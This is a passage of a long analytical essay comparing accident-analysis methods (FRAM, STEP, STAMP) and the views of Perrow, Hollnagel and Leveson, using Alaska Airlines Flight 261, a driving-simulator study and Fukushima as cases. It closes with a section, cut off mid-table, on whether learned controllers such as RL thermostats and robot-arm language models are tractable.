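On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific Ocean off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of its pitch, the up-or-down angle of the nose. Pitch depends partly on the horizontal stabilizer, a small movable wing at the tail. On this type of aircraft, a motor tilts the stabilizer by turning a long screw inside a nut. The nut's threads failed in flight, and the design had no fail-safe device to prevent a disaster.

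According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, the FAA's account of the accident, the threads had worn excessively because the airline had not lubricated the assembly enough. Dry residue was blocking the passage that carries grease to the threads.

Mechanics had two ways to keep the nut safe. They greased it to slow the wear, and they periodically measured the looseness between the screw and the nut, known as end play. A new assembly has between 0.003 and 0.010 inches of end play, and the limit was 0.040. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) records how the airline's intervals for both tasks grew:

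| | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between end play checks |
|---|---|---|
| **1985** | 700 | 5,000 |
| **1988** | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| **1991** | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| **1994** | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| **1996** | 2,550 | 9,550 |
| **After the accident** | 650 | 2,000 |

Some of these extensions happened without anyone considering the jackscrew by itself. From 1988, mechanics greased it at every eighth "A check", a routine inspection. The airline then lengthened the gap between A checks from 125 hours to 150 and later 200, which increased the greasing interval from 1,000 hours to 1,600. When the airline lengthened the gap between its larger "C checks" in 1996, it reviewed the records of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. It did not consider the end play check separately, and the FAA approved the change about a month later.

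The manufacturer had also loosened its guidance. It first recommended lubrication every 600 to 900 hours, but by 1996 it allowed 3,600. The people who set the longer interval had not considered the earlier recommendation, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change. Alaska's lubrication interval was therefore within the current guidance, but its interval for checking end play was not. The guidance for that check was 7,200 hours or 30 months, whichever came first, and the airline counted only the months.

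In September 1997, mechanics measured the end play on the accident aircraft at exactly 0.040 inches. They planned to replace the nut, but the airline had no replacement in stock and the aircraft was due back in service three days later. A lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the plan because 0.040 was within the limit, and ordered a new measurement. His colleagues got 0.033 each time they repeated it, and the aircraft returned to service. The tool may have contributed to the lower figure. In NTSB tests, tools made by the airline read up to 0.005 inches lower than the manufacturer's tool, although the airline maintained that its mechanics had used the manufacturer's tool in 1997.

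### What the functional analysis adds

Woltjer and Hollnagel (2007), in *The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident*, argued that popular linear methods have difficulty with an accident like this. They described the accident as resonance among variations in design, certification, maintenance, safety culture, economic factors and human performance. A diagram in Hollnagel's 2008 slides matches the case and has ten functions, including lubrication, end play checking, jackscrew replacement and maintenance oversight. In the diagram, approvals of maintenance intervals affect both lubrication and end play checking.

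That shared influence is the most useful thing in the diagram because it means the same people could weaken both protections. The NTSB's figures suggest how much this mattered. If mechanics miss one lubrication, the nut goes 1,400 hours without fresh grease on the 1985 schedule but 5,100 hours on the 1996 schedule. The aircraft was flying roughly 300 hours a month, so it crashed about 8,500 to 9,000 hours after the 1997 check. Under any of the airline's earlier intervals, or the manufacturer's 7,200 hours, mechanics would have had to measure the nut again before the crash.

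However, the NTSB had identified the same combination without FRAM. It listed both extended intervals, the FAA's approval of each, and the lack of a fail-safe device as contributing factors. The diagram is a better summary because readers can take in the connections faster than from a report of nearly 200 pages, but that doesn't make it a better explanation.

The NTSB also tested possible explanations, which is not one of FRAM's four steps. For example, the airline had switched to a different grease in December 1997 without the required signatures, and the manufacturer had not finished testing it. The NTSB commissioned wear tests and chemical analyses, and ruled out the new grease as the reason for the excessive wear. Without those tests, an analyst using FRAM would naturally draw the switch as a variation that affected lubrication.

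### Does a worn-out part support the theory?

A nut that loses its threads is a difficult example for a theory that accidents can happen without a broken part. Woltjer and Hollnagel could reply that wear is normal, and that the interesting question is why nobody caught it in time. This reply is persuasive for the period up to September 1997. If the end play was 0.007 inches when the nut was new, it had grown by 0.0015 to 0.0019 inches per 1,000 hours by then, not far above the average of 0.0013 that MD-80 operators reported in a 1991 survey.

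After that, the nut seems to have worn much faster than average. At the average rate, the end play would have been about 0.044 to 0.052 inches by the time of the accident, only slightly over the limit, which wouldn't explain why the threads failed. The mechanic who last greased the nut, four months before the crash, thought the job took about an hour, while the manufacturer estimated 4.5 person-hours. He couldn't remember checking whether grease came out of the top of the nut.

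The airline's other MD-80s had the same maintenance intervals. In August 2000, the airline grounded 18 of them because of doubts about its home-made tools and measured their end play again. All were within the limit. Because wear doesn't reverse, these nuts hadn't exceeded the limit earlier either, although the airline might already have replaced some badly worn ones. As at Lexington, where two other flights found the right runway, an explanation has to include what was different about the aircraft that crashed. Most likely, grease repeatedly failed to reach its nut, which is a failure of one function rather than a coincidence of small variations.

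Flight 261 therefore supports part of Hollnagel's account. Ordinary decisions, most of them reasonable when people made them, removed the margins that would have kept poor lubrication from becoming a disaster. But the crash doesn't support the claim that accidents can happen without a failure. Woltjer and Hollnagel themselves called the maintenance "inadequate" and the safety culture "negligent", words that don't fit normal variability. In Perrow's terms, the crash looks more like a component failure accident, since the loss of the threads led directly to the pilots losing control.

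### One incident, two methods

Herrera and Woltjer (2009) made a more direct comparison in *Comparing a multi-linear (STEP) and systemic (FRAM) method for accident analysis*. They analysed one incident with both FRAM and an established method, Sequentially Timed Events Plotting (STEP).

In February 2003, a Norwegian Air Shuttle Boeing 737 was approaching Oslo when controllers moved it to a different runway at short notice. The approach controller then told the crew to switch to the tower's radio frequency. They acknowledged the instruction but took 86 seconds to switch. In the meantime, the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway failed, and the tower announced this on its frequency, which the crew could not yet hear. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft sank to 460 feet above the ground, about 1,100 feet lower than it should have been. The crew had not noticed how low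 they were, and abandoned the approach because they were still in dense cloud and drifting off course.

An investigator using STEP draws a grid with a time scale along the top and a row for each actor, which can be a person or a piece of equipment. Each entry records one actor doing one thing, and arrows connect it to what followed. The investigator then checks that each row is complete, that the entries are in the right order, and that the earlier events were enough to produce the later ones. Herrera and Woltjer identified three safety problems this way. The aircraft and the tower were not in contact, the two pilots had switched roles without coordinating, and neither pilot knew how low they were.

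For the FRAM analysis, they identified 19 functions and used a list of eleven working conditions, such as training and available time, to describe how each function could vary. This helped them explain some of their STEP findings. They connected the delay in changing frequency to the way pilots with very different experience normally work together. They also learned that pilots had formal limits on late runway changes but tower controllers did not. They suggested that the tower should contact approach control when an expected flight fails to call, and that pilots and controllers should train together.

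Part of this advantage probably came from better information. Herrera and Woltjer drew the STEP chart from the official incident report. The report contained little about normal variation, so they interviewed pilots and controllers to complete the FRAM analysis. An investigator using STEP could have done the same interviews. FRAM did lead them to ask about ordinary work, but the list of working conditions might have prompted the same questions without a model of functions.

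The same two researchers also did both analyses, so what they learned from one could have influenced the other. They acknowledged that analysts would need to study several incidents in different settings before generalising. In a fairer test, two teams would work from the same interview notes, with one team using each method. Pilots and controllers would then judge the recommendations without knowing which team made them.

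### Predicting how drivers overtake

In his 2008 slides, Hollnagel also claimed that people can understand the future by considering "the characteristic variability of the present". Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested a prediction of this kind in a driving simulator and published the results in 2022. Their FRAM model of overtaking on a country road, built to compare human drivers with automation, had 285 functions, 210 of them foreground functions.

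Testing all of these was impractical, so the researchers disturbed two, how the vehicle in front drove and how the oncoming cars drove. The links in the model predicted which of the overtaking driver's functions would be affected. For example, if the vehicle in front drove erratically, the overtaking driver's merging back into the lane should change.

Forty participants each followed a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h along a straight 2.5-kilometre road and tried to overtake it through gaps of 10 or 12 seconds in the oncoming traffic. They did this behind a car in clear weather, behind a truck, and in fog and rain, with three runs in each setting. One run was normal, one had the vehicle in front weaving and braking abruptly, and one had the oncoming cars driving at 120 km/h instead of 100. Half the participants also had a countdown timer to pressure them to overtake early.

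The simulator recorded speeds, distances and lane position. It could not record functions such as judging an oncoming car's speed, so the drivers rated their own timing and precision after each run.

The researchers scored the predictions with signal detection theory, a framework for judging yes-or-no predictions. A hit is a predicted change that occurs, and a false alarm is a predicted change that doesn't. A miss is a change that the model did not predict, and a correct rejection is an accurate prediction of no change. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right:

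accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all predictions

They treated 70% as sufficient. The accuracy in each condition was:

| | Erratic vehicle in front, no timer | Erratic vehicle in front, timer | Faster oncoming cars, no timer | Faster oncoming cars, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car, clear weather** | 79% | 79% | 53% | 47% |
| **Truck** | 75% | 79% | 27% | 67% |
| **Fog and rain** | 64% | 68% | 53% | 53% |

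The researchers concluded that the model had limited predictive validity. It met their standard in the basic setting when they disturbed the vehicle in front, but not when they disturbed the oncoming cars.

Even the successful result is weaker than it looks. The published percentages and list of errors imply these counts for the basic setting without a timer:

| | Predicted to change | Predicted not to change |
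|---|---|---|
| **Erratic vehicle in front** | 22 of 23 changed | 5 of 5 changed |
| **Faster oncoming cars** | 5 of 8 changed | 4 of 7 changed |

Predicting that every function would change, without using the model, would have been 96% accurate in the first case and 60% in the second, beating the model both times. The researchers considered using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing, but chose accuracy partly because the coefficient penalises models with a wide scope more heavily. Calculated from the same counts, the coefficient is about −0.09 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so the model did no better than chance. These figures are imprecise because the researchers tested very few functions that the model predicted would stay the same.

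The experiment may also have been unfair to the model, because the scoring made it too easy for a function to count as changed. The researchers used the 95% confidence interval around the group's average in the normal run as the range of everyday variation. But that interval shows how precisely they knew the average, not how much a driver varies from one run to the next.

Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 among 20 drivers, so the confidence interval extends about 4.7 either side of the average. If the correlation between a driver's two undisturbed runs is 0.5, the runs will typically differ by about 8, and the test would usually report a change even without any disturbance. This could explain why nearly everything seemed to change when the vehicle in front drove erratically. Some of the model's misses may also not have been real. The researchers recognised that repeating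 the normal runs would have shown everyday variation better.

### Calibration rather than validation

The researchers found that the model could not be relied on in new conditions without changes, which accuracy alone doesn't fully show. With faster oncoming cars, the model was 53% accurate both in clear weather and in fog and rain, but it was right about a different set of functions in each. A third of the functions moved from one scoring category to another between the two weather conditions, for example from a hit to a false alarm.

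The results for time pressure are harder to interpret. The drivers' own ratings gave no evidence that the timer made them feel more rushed, but almost all the drivers with a timer tried to overtake before it ran out.

In principle, it isn't surprising that the predictions failed to carry over, since fog or a truck may call for a new instantiation. But this limits how a safety manager can use the model. If analysts have to revise it for every new condition, they need to know how the condition will affect people before the model can predict the effect.

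The researchers concluded that their procedure was suitable for calibrating a FRAM model but not for validating it. Calibrating a model means adjusting it to fit observations better, while validating it means showing that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The researchers could now revise the links to the 13 functions that the model had got wrong in the basic setting. But the revised model would fit the same 40 drivers better because it had been adjusted to match them, so they would need a new group of drivers to test whether its predictions had improved.

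They thought the model had too many functions to validate completely. They were also unsure whether they could disturb one function without affecting others, and how strong a disturbance needed to be. They could not tell whether the poor results came from FRAM itself or from how they had applied it.

A more important limitation for Hollnagel's theory is that the researchers disturbed only one function at a time. They therefore tested whether individual links existed, but not resonance. A driver who can cope with either an erratic car or faster oncoming traffic might not cope with both. The researchers acknowledged that some functions might change only when several inputs vary. Testing every combination would be impractical, but testing a few chosen in advance would have come closer to testing resonance.

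### Would two analysts agree?

A method can't be valid unless it is reliable, meaning that different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, get similar results. The usual test is to have people analyse the same case independently and compare their answers. The Munich researchers considered this test inappropriate for large FRAM models, because two models of the same work are unlikely to match even if one person makes both. Herrera and Woltjer, for example, had no fixed rule for how finely to divide the work, so "Oslo approach control" and "change frequency" each counted as one function.

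The Munich researchers recommended combining interviews, observation and documents to make a model more trustworthy. They also recommended testing agreement on small models first. Software can check whether a model's links are complete and consistent, but not whether they are true.

Expecting analysts to disagree is a poor reason not to measure how much they do. It would be unreasonable to require identical diagrams, but a manager needs to know whether two teams would recommend monitoring the same things. Suppose each of two analysts marks 20 of 100 links as critical, and they agree about 80 of the 100. That sounds good, but they would agree about 68 on average if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

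κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. The analysts agree on only ten of the 20 links each calls critical, so the choice of analyst determines half of the links the manager is told to monitor.

In healthcare, analysts have often asked the people who do the work whether a model looks right. They have done this for models of giving drugs to patients and applying fluoride varnish to children's teeth. This works well for correcting mistakes about normal practice, because staff know a great deal that isn't in any procedure. But staff can't confirm a combination of variations that none of them has seen, which is what an analyst most hopes to find.

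The method can also take a lot of time. In healthcare, Furniss and colleagues' intensive care team met roughly monthly for nine months to study infusions. A hospital could justify this for a few important activities, but hardly for every incident. Practitioners in many industries find methods of this kind difficult and slow, and often keep using older ones they know.

### An aid to understanding

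A defender of FRAM could say that the method shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts. The Swedish nuclear regulator wrote in its preface to Hollnagel's *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment* (2013) that the purpose of an analysis model is to make the phenomenon being studied understandable.

The Munich researchers partly accepted this idea. A sound theory and experts' judgement that the model is realistic may be enough if analysts use FRAM only to learn how an activity works, but analysts who use it to estimate or predict performance need evidence that the predictions come true. The researchers considered it an open question whether FRAM is useful for learning how an activity works, and thought this would be difficult to settle objectively.

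This defence is reasonable for a hospital team that wants to learn how its nurses give drugs, but it limits what a FRAM analysis can be used to show. The Swedish report concerns the risks of organisational change, and assessing a risk means judging what might happen. If FRAM is only an aid to understanding, a regulator can't treat an analysis that finds no dangerous combination as evidence that a reorganisation is safe. The Munich researchers similarly warned against using their approach for final decisions about approving safety-critical designs. Hollnagel also couldn't count accidents described with FRAM as evidence for functional resonance, because an analyst can probably draw a plausible diagram of almost any accident.

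Researchers can test even understanding, because people who understand an activity should be better at saying what would happen if part of it changed. In 1996, for example, Alaska Airlines could have asked an analyst what would happen if it lengthened the intervals for both lubrication and end play checks. A useful answer would have been that each task protected against mistakes in the other, so the airline should keep at least one interval short. To test the method, one group of staff could build a FRAM model before a planned change, while another spent the same number of hours interviewing colleagues. Researchers could then ask both groups similar questions and, after the change, compare their answers with what happened.

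## Does variable performance replace structure as the explanation of accidents?

A FRAM model contains the functions whose performance varies and the links through which they affect one another. Even if the model made accurate predictions, people could disagree about whether the variation or the links explain an accident better. Hollnagel explained accidents mainly by the variation, and Perrow mainly by the links.

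### The case for variability

The best argument for Hollnagel's view is that a system's structure is usually much the same on the day of an accident as it was the day before. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on healthcare, gives the example of an activity that fails once in 10,000 attempts. A feature that was present all 10,000 times can't by itself explain why one attempt turned out differently.

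Links can also change with conditions. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife. Diverted flights had filled the small airport, so aircraft had to taxi along the runway that others needed for take-off. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the American organisational theorist Karl Weick used this disaster to argue that complexity and coupling depend on the situation. The same airport would have been far more loosely coupled on a clear, quiet day.

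Perrow's labels also have a doubtful origin, since he admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some systems on his chart based on a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If he did, their positions can't explain their accident rates. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues quote this footnote in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and add that the chart fits the accident record badly. Perrow put nuclear weapons and airliners in the worst quadrant, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put mining in the loosely coupled half, but it has always been dangerous.

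This mismatch is less damaging than it looks, because Perrow's theory covers only system accidents, which he expected to be rare. A more serious problem is that he gave each industry a single position. Leveson and colleagues point out that nuclear plants in different countries have different designs, and that engineers usually have some control over how complex and tightly coupled a design is. The owner of a particular plant therefore learns little from the industry's position.

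### The case for structure

Perrow's defenders can reply that a variation spreads only where something connects one function to another. In Hollnagel's own fourth principle, the effects of variation spread through tight couplings. In the white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues likewise write that an analyst using FRAM defines resonance from "dependencies and couplings among functions". Variability can't replace coupling in this account, because the account needs coupling to explain how variation spreads.

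The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows that a single interaction between components can cause an accident. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and a sensor produced a brief false signal. Such noise was normal and expected, but the software treated it as a sign that the spacecraft had landed and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. Leveson and colleagues stress that the legs, the software and the engines all performed as specified. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

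This case poses a problem for both Perrow and Hollnagel. Perrow thought accidents begin with failures, but no component had failed. Hollnagel could call the noise ordinary variability, but it would have been harmless if the software had ignored it until the spacecraft was close to the ground. Engineers could have prevented the accident by changing the link between the noise and the software, without reducing the noise itself.

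### What can happen, and when

A natural compromise is that structure determines which accidents can happen, and variability determines when they happen. The time limit at Three Mile Island shows how this might work. The steam generators there could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other designs allowed fifteen or thirty. Suppose a crew has to restore the water before that happens, and that crews take 10 minutes on average, with a normal distribution. The chance that a crew is too late would be:

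| Time available | If crews' times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes | If it is 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **3 minutes** | 99.0% | 99.98% |
| **15 minutes** | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| **30 minutes** | Practically zero | Practically zero |

With 15 minutes available, making crews more consistent cuts the risk to about an eighth. With 30 minutes, it hardly changes the risk. With three minutes, it raises the risk slightly, because only an unusually fast crew can succeed. Whether a manager should reduce variability therefore depends on how much time the design allows.

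The better explanation also depends on what an investigator is comparing. Layout can't explain a difference between two days at one airport, because it is the same on both. But it may explain a good deal of the difference between airports, as it did when the FAA found common features among those with the most wrong-runway events.

Perrow could probably accept the compromise. In his account, trivial failures start an accident, and nobody can foresee which combination will occur. He would add that a government deciding whether to allow a plant needs to know what could happen there more than it needs to know when.

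Hollnagel would have stronger objections. People make and break links as they work, for instance when a nurse asks a colleague for an extra check, so structure is not simply a fixed background to their performance. He also held that adjustments explain why accidents usually don't happen, which is a larger role than determining when they do.

Whether something counts as structure or variability also depends on the period under study. Each time Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval for greasing its jackscrews, managers were adjusting to business demands. For the mechanics who worked to the new schedule, the longer interval was part of the structure. An investigator studying one flight would therefore treat the interval as structure, while one studying fifteen years of maintenance could treat the changes to it as variability.

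Even if variability determines when an accident happens, the timing may still be unpredictable. The Munich driving experiment tested much simpler predictions, and they did not carry over reliably from one condition to another.

### Three kinds of advice for Fukushima

The disagreement matters most when someone has to decide what to do with a dangerous plant. An earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011. The reactors shut down, but their fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. The tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. Leveson writes that the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but had neither the power to act nor working instruments to show what was happening.

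Perrow considered the Fukushima disaster fairly commonplace apart from its size. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011), he blamed a willingness to let energy, economic power and political power concentrate. He accepted that better regulation, design and training can always prevent some accidents, but concluded that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

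Researchers in Hollnagel's tradition looked for ways to make such plants safer. Yoshizawa, Oba and Kitamura, in *Study on Improving Safety by Applying Safety-II Concept*, analysed how staff restored the flow of water into the Unit 3 reactor. They wanted to learn from a success within the disaster. This is typical of Safety-II, Hollnagel's approach of trying to make more things go right. Kitamura had also drawn safety lessons for nuclear plants in an earlier paper, *Extraction of Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. Lee and Lee applied FRAM to the accident and recommended the method for managing risk across a whole system.

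Hollnagel (2010) wanted every level of an organisation to be able to learn from the past, monitor current developments, anticipate future ones and respond. At Fukushima, that might have meant reviewing the estimates of tsunami height and practising how to cool a reactor without power. Leveson's example suggests the simpler change of putting the electrical equipment where a flood can't reach it.

| | Advice before the tsunami | Main difficulty |
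|---|---|---|
| **Perrow** | Close the plant, or redesign it so that one event can't disable so much | People still need electricity, and other sources have their own hazards |
| **Hollnagel** | Watch for changing threats and prepare staff to improvise | Staff can't improvise without equipment, information and time |
| **Leveson** | Protect the backup power and the instruments | Someone has to take the flood seriously beforehand |

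The recovery at Unit 3 shows both the value and the limits of Hollnagel's remedy, since staff restored the water but the core still melted.

Redesign has limits too. Hollnagel quotes Perrow in one of his slides as saying that complex systems exist mostly because nobody knows how to get the same output from linear ones. Leveson and colleagues are more optimistic and cite air traffic control, where designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited connections and kept aircraft well apart. But they concede that linear, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient.

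Critics could fairly say that Hollnagel's remedy makes dangerous systems look manageable. An organisation can always monitor and train more, so a manager who follows his advice may never reach the point of deciding to shut a system down. Haavik and colleagues ask when a system becomes too complex, or changes too much, for resilience efforts to work. Perrow's answer was to close such systems, at least those in his worst quadrant that could kill hundreds of people. Hollnagel's chart also has a worst quadrant, but he and Speziali used the chart to recommend investigation methods rather than closures.

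The charge isn't decisive, because governments have already allowed many such plants. Even if Perrow was right that some should close, their staff have to run them safely until they close, and he offered those staff much less help than Hollnagel did.

### High-reliability organisations

Another group of researchers had challenged Perrow's pessimism more directly. From the 1980s, Weick, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations that had few accidents despite obvious dangers. They called such operations high-reliability organisations.

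Perrow doubted that an organisation could be both centralised and decentralised, but the high-reliability researchers replied that some organisations switch between the two. An aircraft carrier, for example, has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

Leveson and colleagues argue that this arrangement works because aborting a landing at sea is almost always safe, whereas a pilot who aborts one at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They also consider carriers and air traffic control to be loosely coupled, partly because the researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights. If that is right, the best-known high-reliability organisations don't refute Perrow, because they fall outside his highest-risk quadrant.

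Resilience engineering disagrees with Perrow less directly. Haavik and colleagues observe that resilience engineers and Perrow both treat people and technology as one system, while high-reliability researchers concentrate on the organisation. They add that high-reliability researchers ask what unusually safe organisations do differently, so that others can copy it, whereas resilience engineers assume that success and failure come from the same kinds of work, and study any organisation where that work is hard to specify.

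The two schools often give different advice about variability. Operators in many high-reliability organisations avoid unfamiliar conditions and follow procedures strictly, which keeps the system in states they understand. Resilience engineers more often recommend a wider range of responses, to match the variety of situations people face. Both approaches can work, and Haavik and colleagues cite an observation that some railways have excellent safety records without relying on resilience.

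They also describe a children's intensive care unit that gave bedside nurses more training and authority. Deaths fell during the change, and very few nurses left. But the unit's leaders had to shield it constantly from the rest of the hospital, and it eventually returned to its old practices. This is only one unit, and other things may have changed at the same time, but the case suggests that practices from an aircraft carrier are hard to sustain in an organisation with more outside pressure.

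### Safety-I and Safety-II

In the white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues turned the argument about variability into a general view of safety. They defined Safety-I as making sure that as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-I, managers look for causes after an accident, then remove them or add barriers. Safety-II means making sure that as many things as possible go right, so managers study everyday work and help people adjust to changing conditions.

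Hollnagel and colleagues argued that rules alone can't make healthcare safe, partly because staff have no time to follow them all. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force. They concluded that managers can't achieve safety "by imposing constraints on normal work".

They called Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and did not propose abandoning Safety-I. They accepted that most harmful events in healthcare are simple enough for familiar methods, or at least that treating them as simple has no serious consequences. The claim for Safety-II is therefore narrower than the slogan implies, because it concerns only the growing number of cases in which those methods don't work.

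Several critics thought this contrast misrepresented existing practice. Leveson argued that purely reactive safety management has never been the norm, since hospitals don't wait for an infection before they sterilise instruments. Writing about patient safety in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, Lawton (2018) argued that people shouldn't dismiss Safety-I just because what managers do in its name often falls short of its original systems thinking. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticised Safety-II, resilience engineering and two similar movements, which he collectively called the "New-View".

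### Leveson's objections

In a later paper on healthcare, which develops her 2020 critique, Leveson objects that Hollnagel never defines "going right". A chemical plant might meet its daily production quota but release toxic chemicals. If managers raise production, more things go right, but pollution may also increase, so increasing what goes right doesn't necessarily reduce what goes wrong.

The white paper gives a partial answer. Hollnagel and colleagues wrote that clinical work goes right when it achieves its stated purposes, and safety could be one of those purposes. But they also claimed that their definition resolves the possible conflict between safety and productivity, and Leveson's example of the chemical plant shows that it does not.

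Measuring success has a related problem. If "right" only means "without an accident", counting successes adds no information to counting accidents, and it makes changes in the accident rate harder to see. When accidents double from one in 10,000 attempts to two, the success rate falls only from 99.99% to 99.98%. If "right" means something broader, the success rate can rise while accidents become more common.

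Haavik and colleagues add that researchers need some idea of what could go wrong before they can recognise what went right. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, senior managers were celebrating a good record on occupational accidents just before the blowout in 2010. They could learn little about the risk of a blowout from their success in preventing occupational accidents.

Leveson also objects that variability matters for safety only when it takes performance outside a safe boundary. Engineers have to keep performance inside that boundary, or design the system so that crossing it does no harm. Constraining what people do can be right even when it occasionally prevents a good outcome, and she gives the example of locked cockpit doors. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, but locked doors are still worthwhile because attempts to break in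 are a greater danger.

She is right about constraints, and the white paper goes too far in rejecting them. But her boundaries need to be placed carefully. Nine steps in preparing a patient for surgery can each stay within their usual limits and still add up to a dangerous delay. A designer could limit the total time, but first has to realise that the total matters. An analyst who has studied how the steps combine is more likely to realise this.

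Leveson also warns that learning from success makes people overconfident. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how operators used it combined to cause a massive overdose. A long record can mislead in the same way. Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor had operated for nearly 40 years before the tsunami. Even a plant with an unacceptable 7% chance of disaster every year would have about one chance in 18 of running for 40 years without one.

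Hollnagel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection when they told managers to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure" and not to look only for evidence that all was well. Their better defence is that studying how people succeed differs from counting how often they succeed. A manager who watched nurses prepare patients might notice that nobody was clearly responsible for giving a drug, even if no patient had yet needed the drug.

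Leveson replies that investigators already know why things usually go right, because they trained the people and designed the equipment. Her argument is more convincing for brakes than for hospitals. In her own example of the drug missed before surgery, the hospital evidently did not know how its normal work was done.

Leveson's best evidence is still the fall in aviation accidents. Hollnagel and colleagues could answer that they had listed aviation among the tractable, well-engineered systems, where people need only small adjustments, so its record shows less about intractable systems such as emergency departments. But if Leveson is right that air transport is constantly changing, the record is strong evidence that design can prevent accidents in an intractable system.

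The white paper appeared five years before the 2020 version of Leveson's critique, so it addresses her argument only indirectly. In *A risk science perspective*, Aven (2022) reviewed the later discussion and observed that the literature on Safety-I, Safety-II and Leveson's alternative contains little about risk. This gap is important because, without estimating a disaster's likelihood and severity, nobody can judge whether thousands of days without an accident justify accepting the risk of one.

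### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson calls her approach Safety-III. It rests on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents result from inadequate control. Control here includes procedures, design and shared values as well as direct orders.

In the method Leveson and colleagues describe, an analyst starts with the losses to prevent and turns them into safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The analyst then maps who or what enforces each constraint, from equipment and operators up to managers and regulators. Instructions pass down this structure and feedback passes up. Every controller also needs a process model, a representation of the state of whatever it controls. A person's process model is a mental model. In the Mars Polar Lander, it was the software's record of whether the spacecraft had landed, which was wrong when the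 engines shut down.

At Fukushima, one constraint was that water must keep cooling the fuel. Operators needed pumps to enforce it and gauges to check whether it was met. Both depended on electricity, so one flood could take away control and feedback together. An analyst could have found this in the plant's drawings without estimating how much the operators' performance varied.

STAMP analysts, however, also study how budget and schedule pressure weakens controls over time. In one study of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, Leveson and colleagues found that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because engineers would have to redo more work. It would also make the design much less safe.

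Hollnagel seems to have changed his mind about how to classify STAMP. In 2008 he and Speziali grouped it with FRAM as a method suited to tightly coupled, intractable systems. In the later white paper, he and his colleagues listed it with the Swiss cheese model among methods for reasoning backwards from an accident to its causes. The earlier classification is fairer because an analyst using STAMP looks for feedback loops and doesn't assume a single chain of causes.

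STAMP shares a weakness with Reason's Swiss cheese model. After almost any accident, an investigator using STAMP can name a constraint that nobody enforced, much as an investigator using Reason's model can find a hole in the defences. The explanation is more convincing if someone identified the constraint before the accident.

Leveson accepts that designers can't give people unlimited information or the means to control everything, so resilience will always have limits. Like Hollnagel, she therefore expects people to face some surprises that their procedures don't cover. They disagree about how many of those surprises designers could have prevented.

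## Is a learned controller tractable, and does its performance vary in Hollnagel's sense?

In his 2009 book on the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, Hollnagel claims that machines need a complete specification of every component, how the components fit together, and the surroundings, which should preferably stay constant. When the surroundings vary, people act as a buffer. He also claims that machines trade thoroughness for efficiency only where designers have built the trade-off in, and that they do it by algorithm, while people use rules of thumb.

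Both claims are less secure for a learned controller, because nobody writes out the rule by which it acts.

### A rule that nobody wrote

Engineers need to know how an engine's parts work to build it, but to train a controller they only need to know the training method. Training gives them a record of every parameter, and anyone with a copy can run the controller, but no document explains what the parameters do together. Qwen3-32B, a language model used in an experiment below, has about 32 billion parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second would take about a thousand years and still wouldn't show what the model will do with a particular request.

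A learned controller is therefore completely specified in the sense that there are exact instructions for running it, but not in the sense that anyone can explain how it works. Hollnagel's claim relies on the assumption that the two go together, as does Leveson's argument that people must understand an engineered system because they could not have built it otherwise.

Hollnagel's claim about constant surroundings is too strong even for an ordinary thermostat, which copes with weather that nobody predicted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a learned controller that does something similar. Its developers trained it entirely in a simulation of the building, then ran it in a real home without further training. The controller still worked, although the simulation could not accurately reproduce all the warmth from the sun. It varied the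 valve openings most in the living room, which is large and gets the most sun.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can control a pair of robot arms without any training on robots. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 42 simulated tasks, such as organising a table. The model uses camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and a conventional program plans the path. Occasionally the program produced an unstable plan that swung an arm across the table. The researchers then stopped every motion after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could check new images before continuing, and the average score rose from 34.7 to 38.0 out of 100. Here the learned model acts as the buffer, absorbing variation from the conventional program. It is not yet a very good buffer, since only 31% of attempts succeeded completely.

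### Applying the tests of tractability

Training produces an unusual combination of answers to the tests:

| | Do people know how it works? | Is the description short? | Does it hold still? |
|---|---|---|---|
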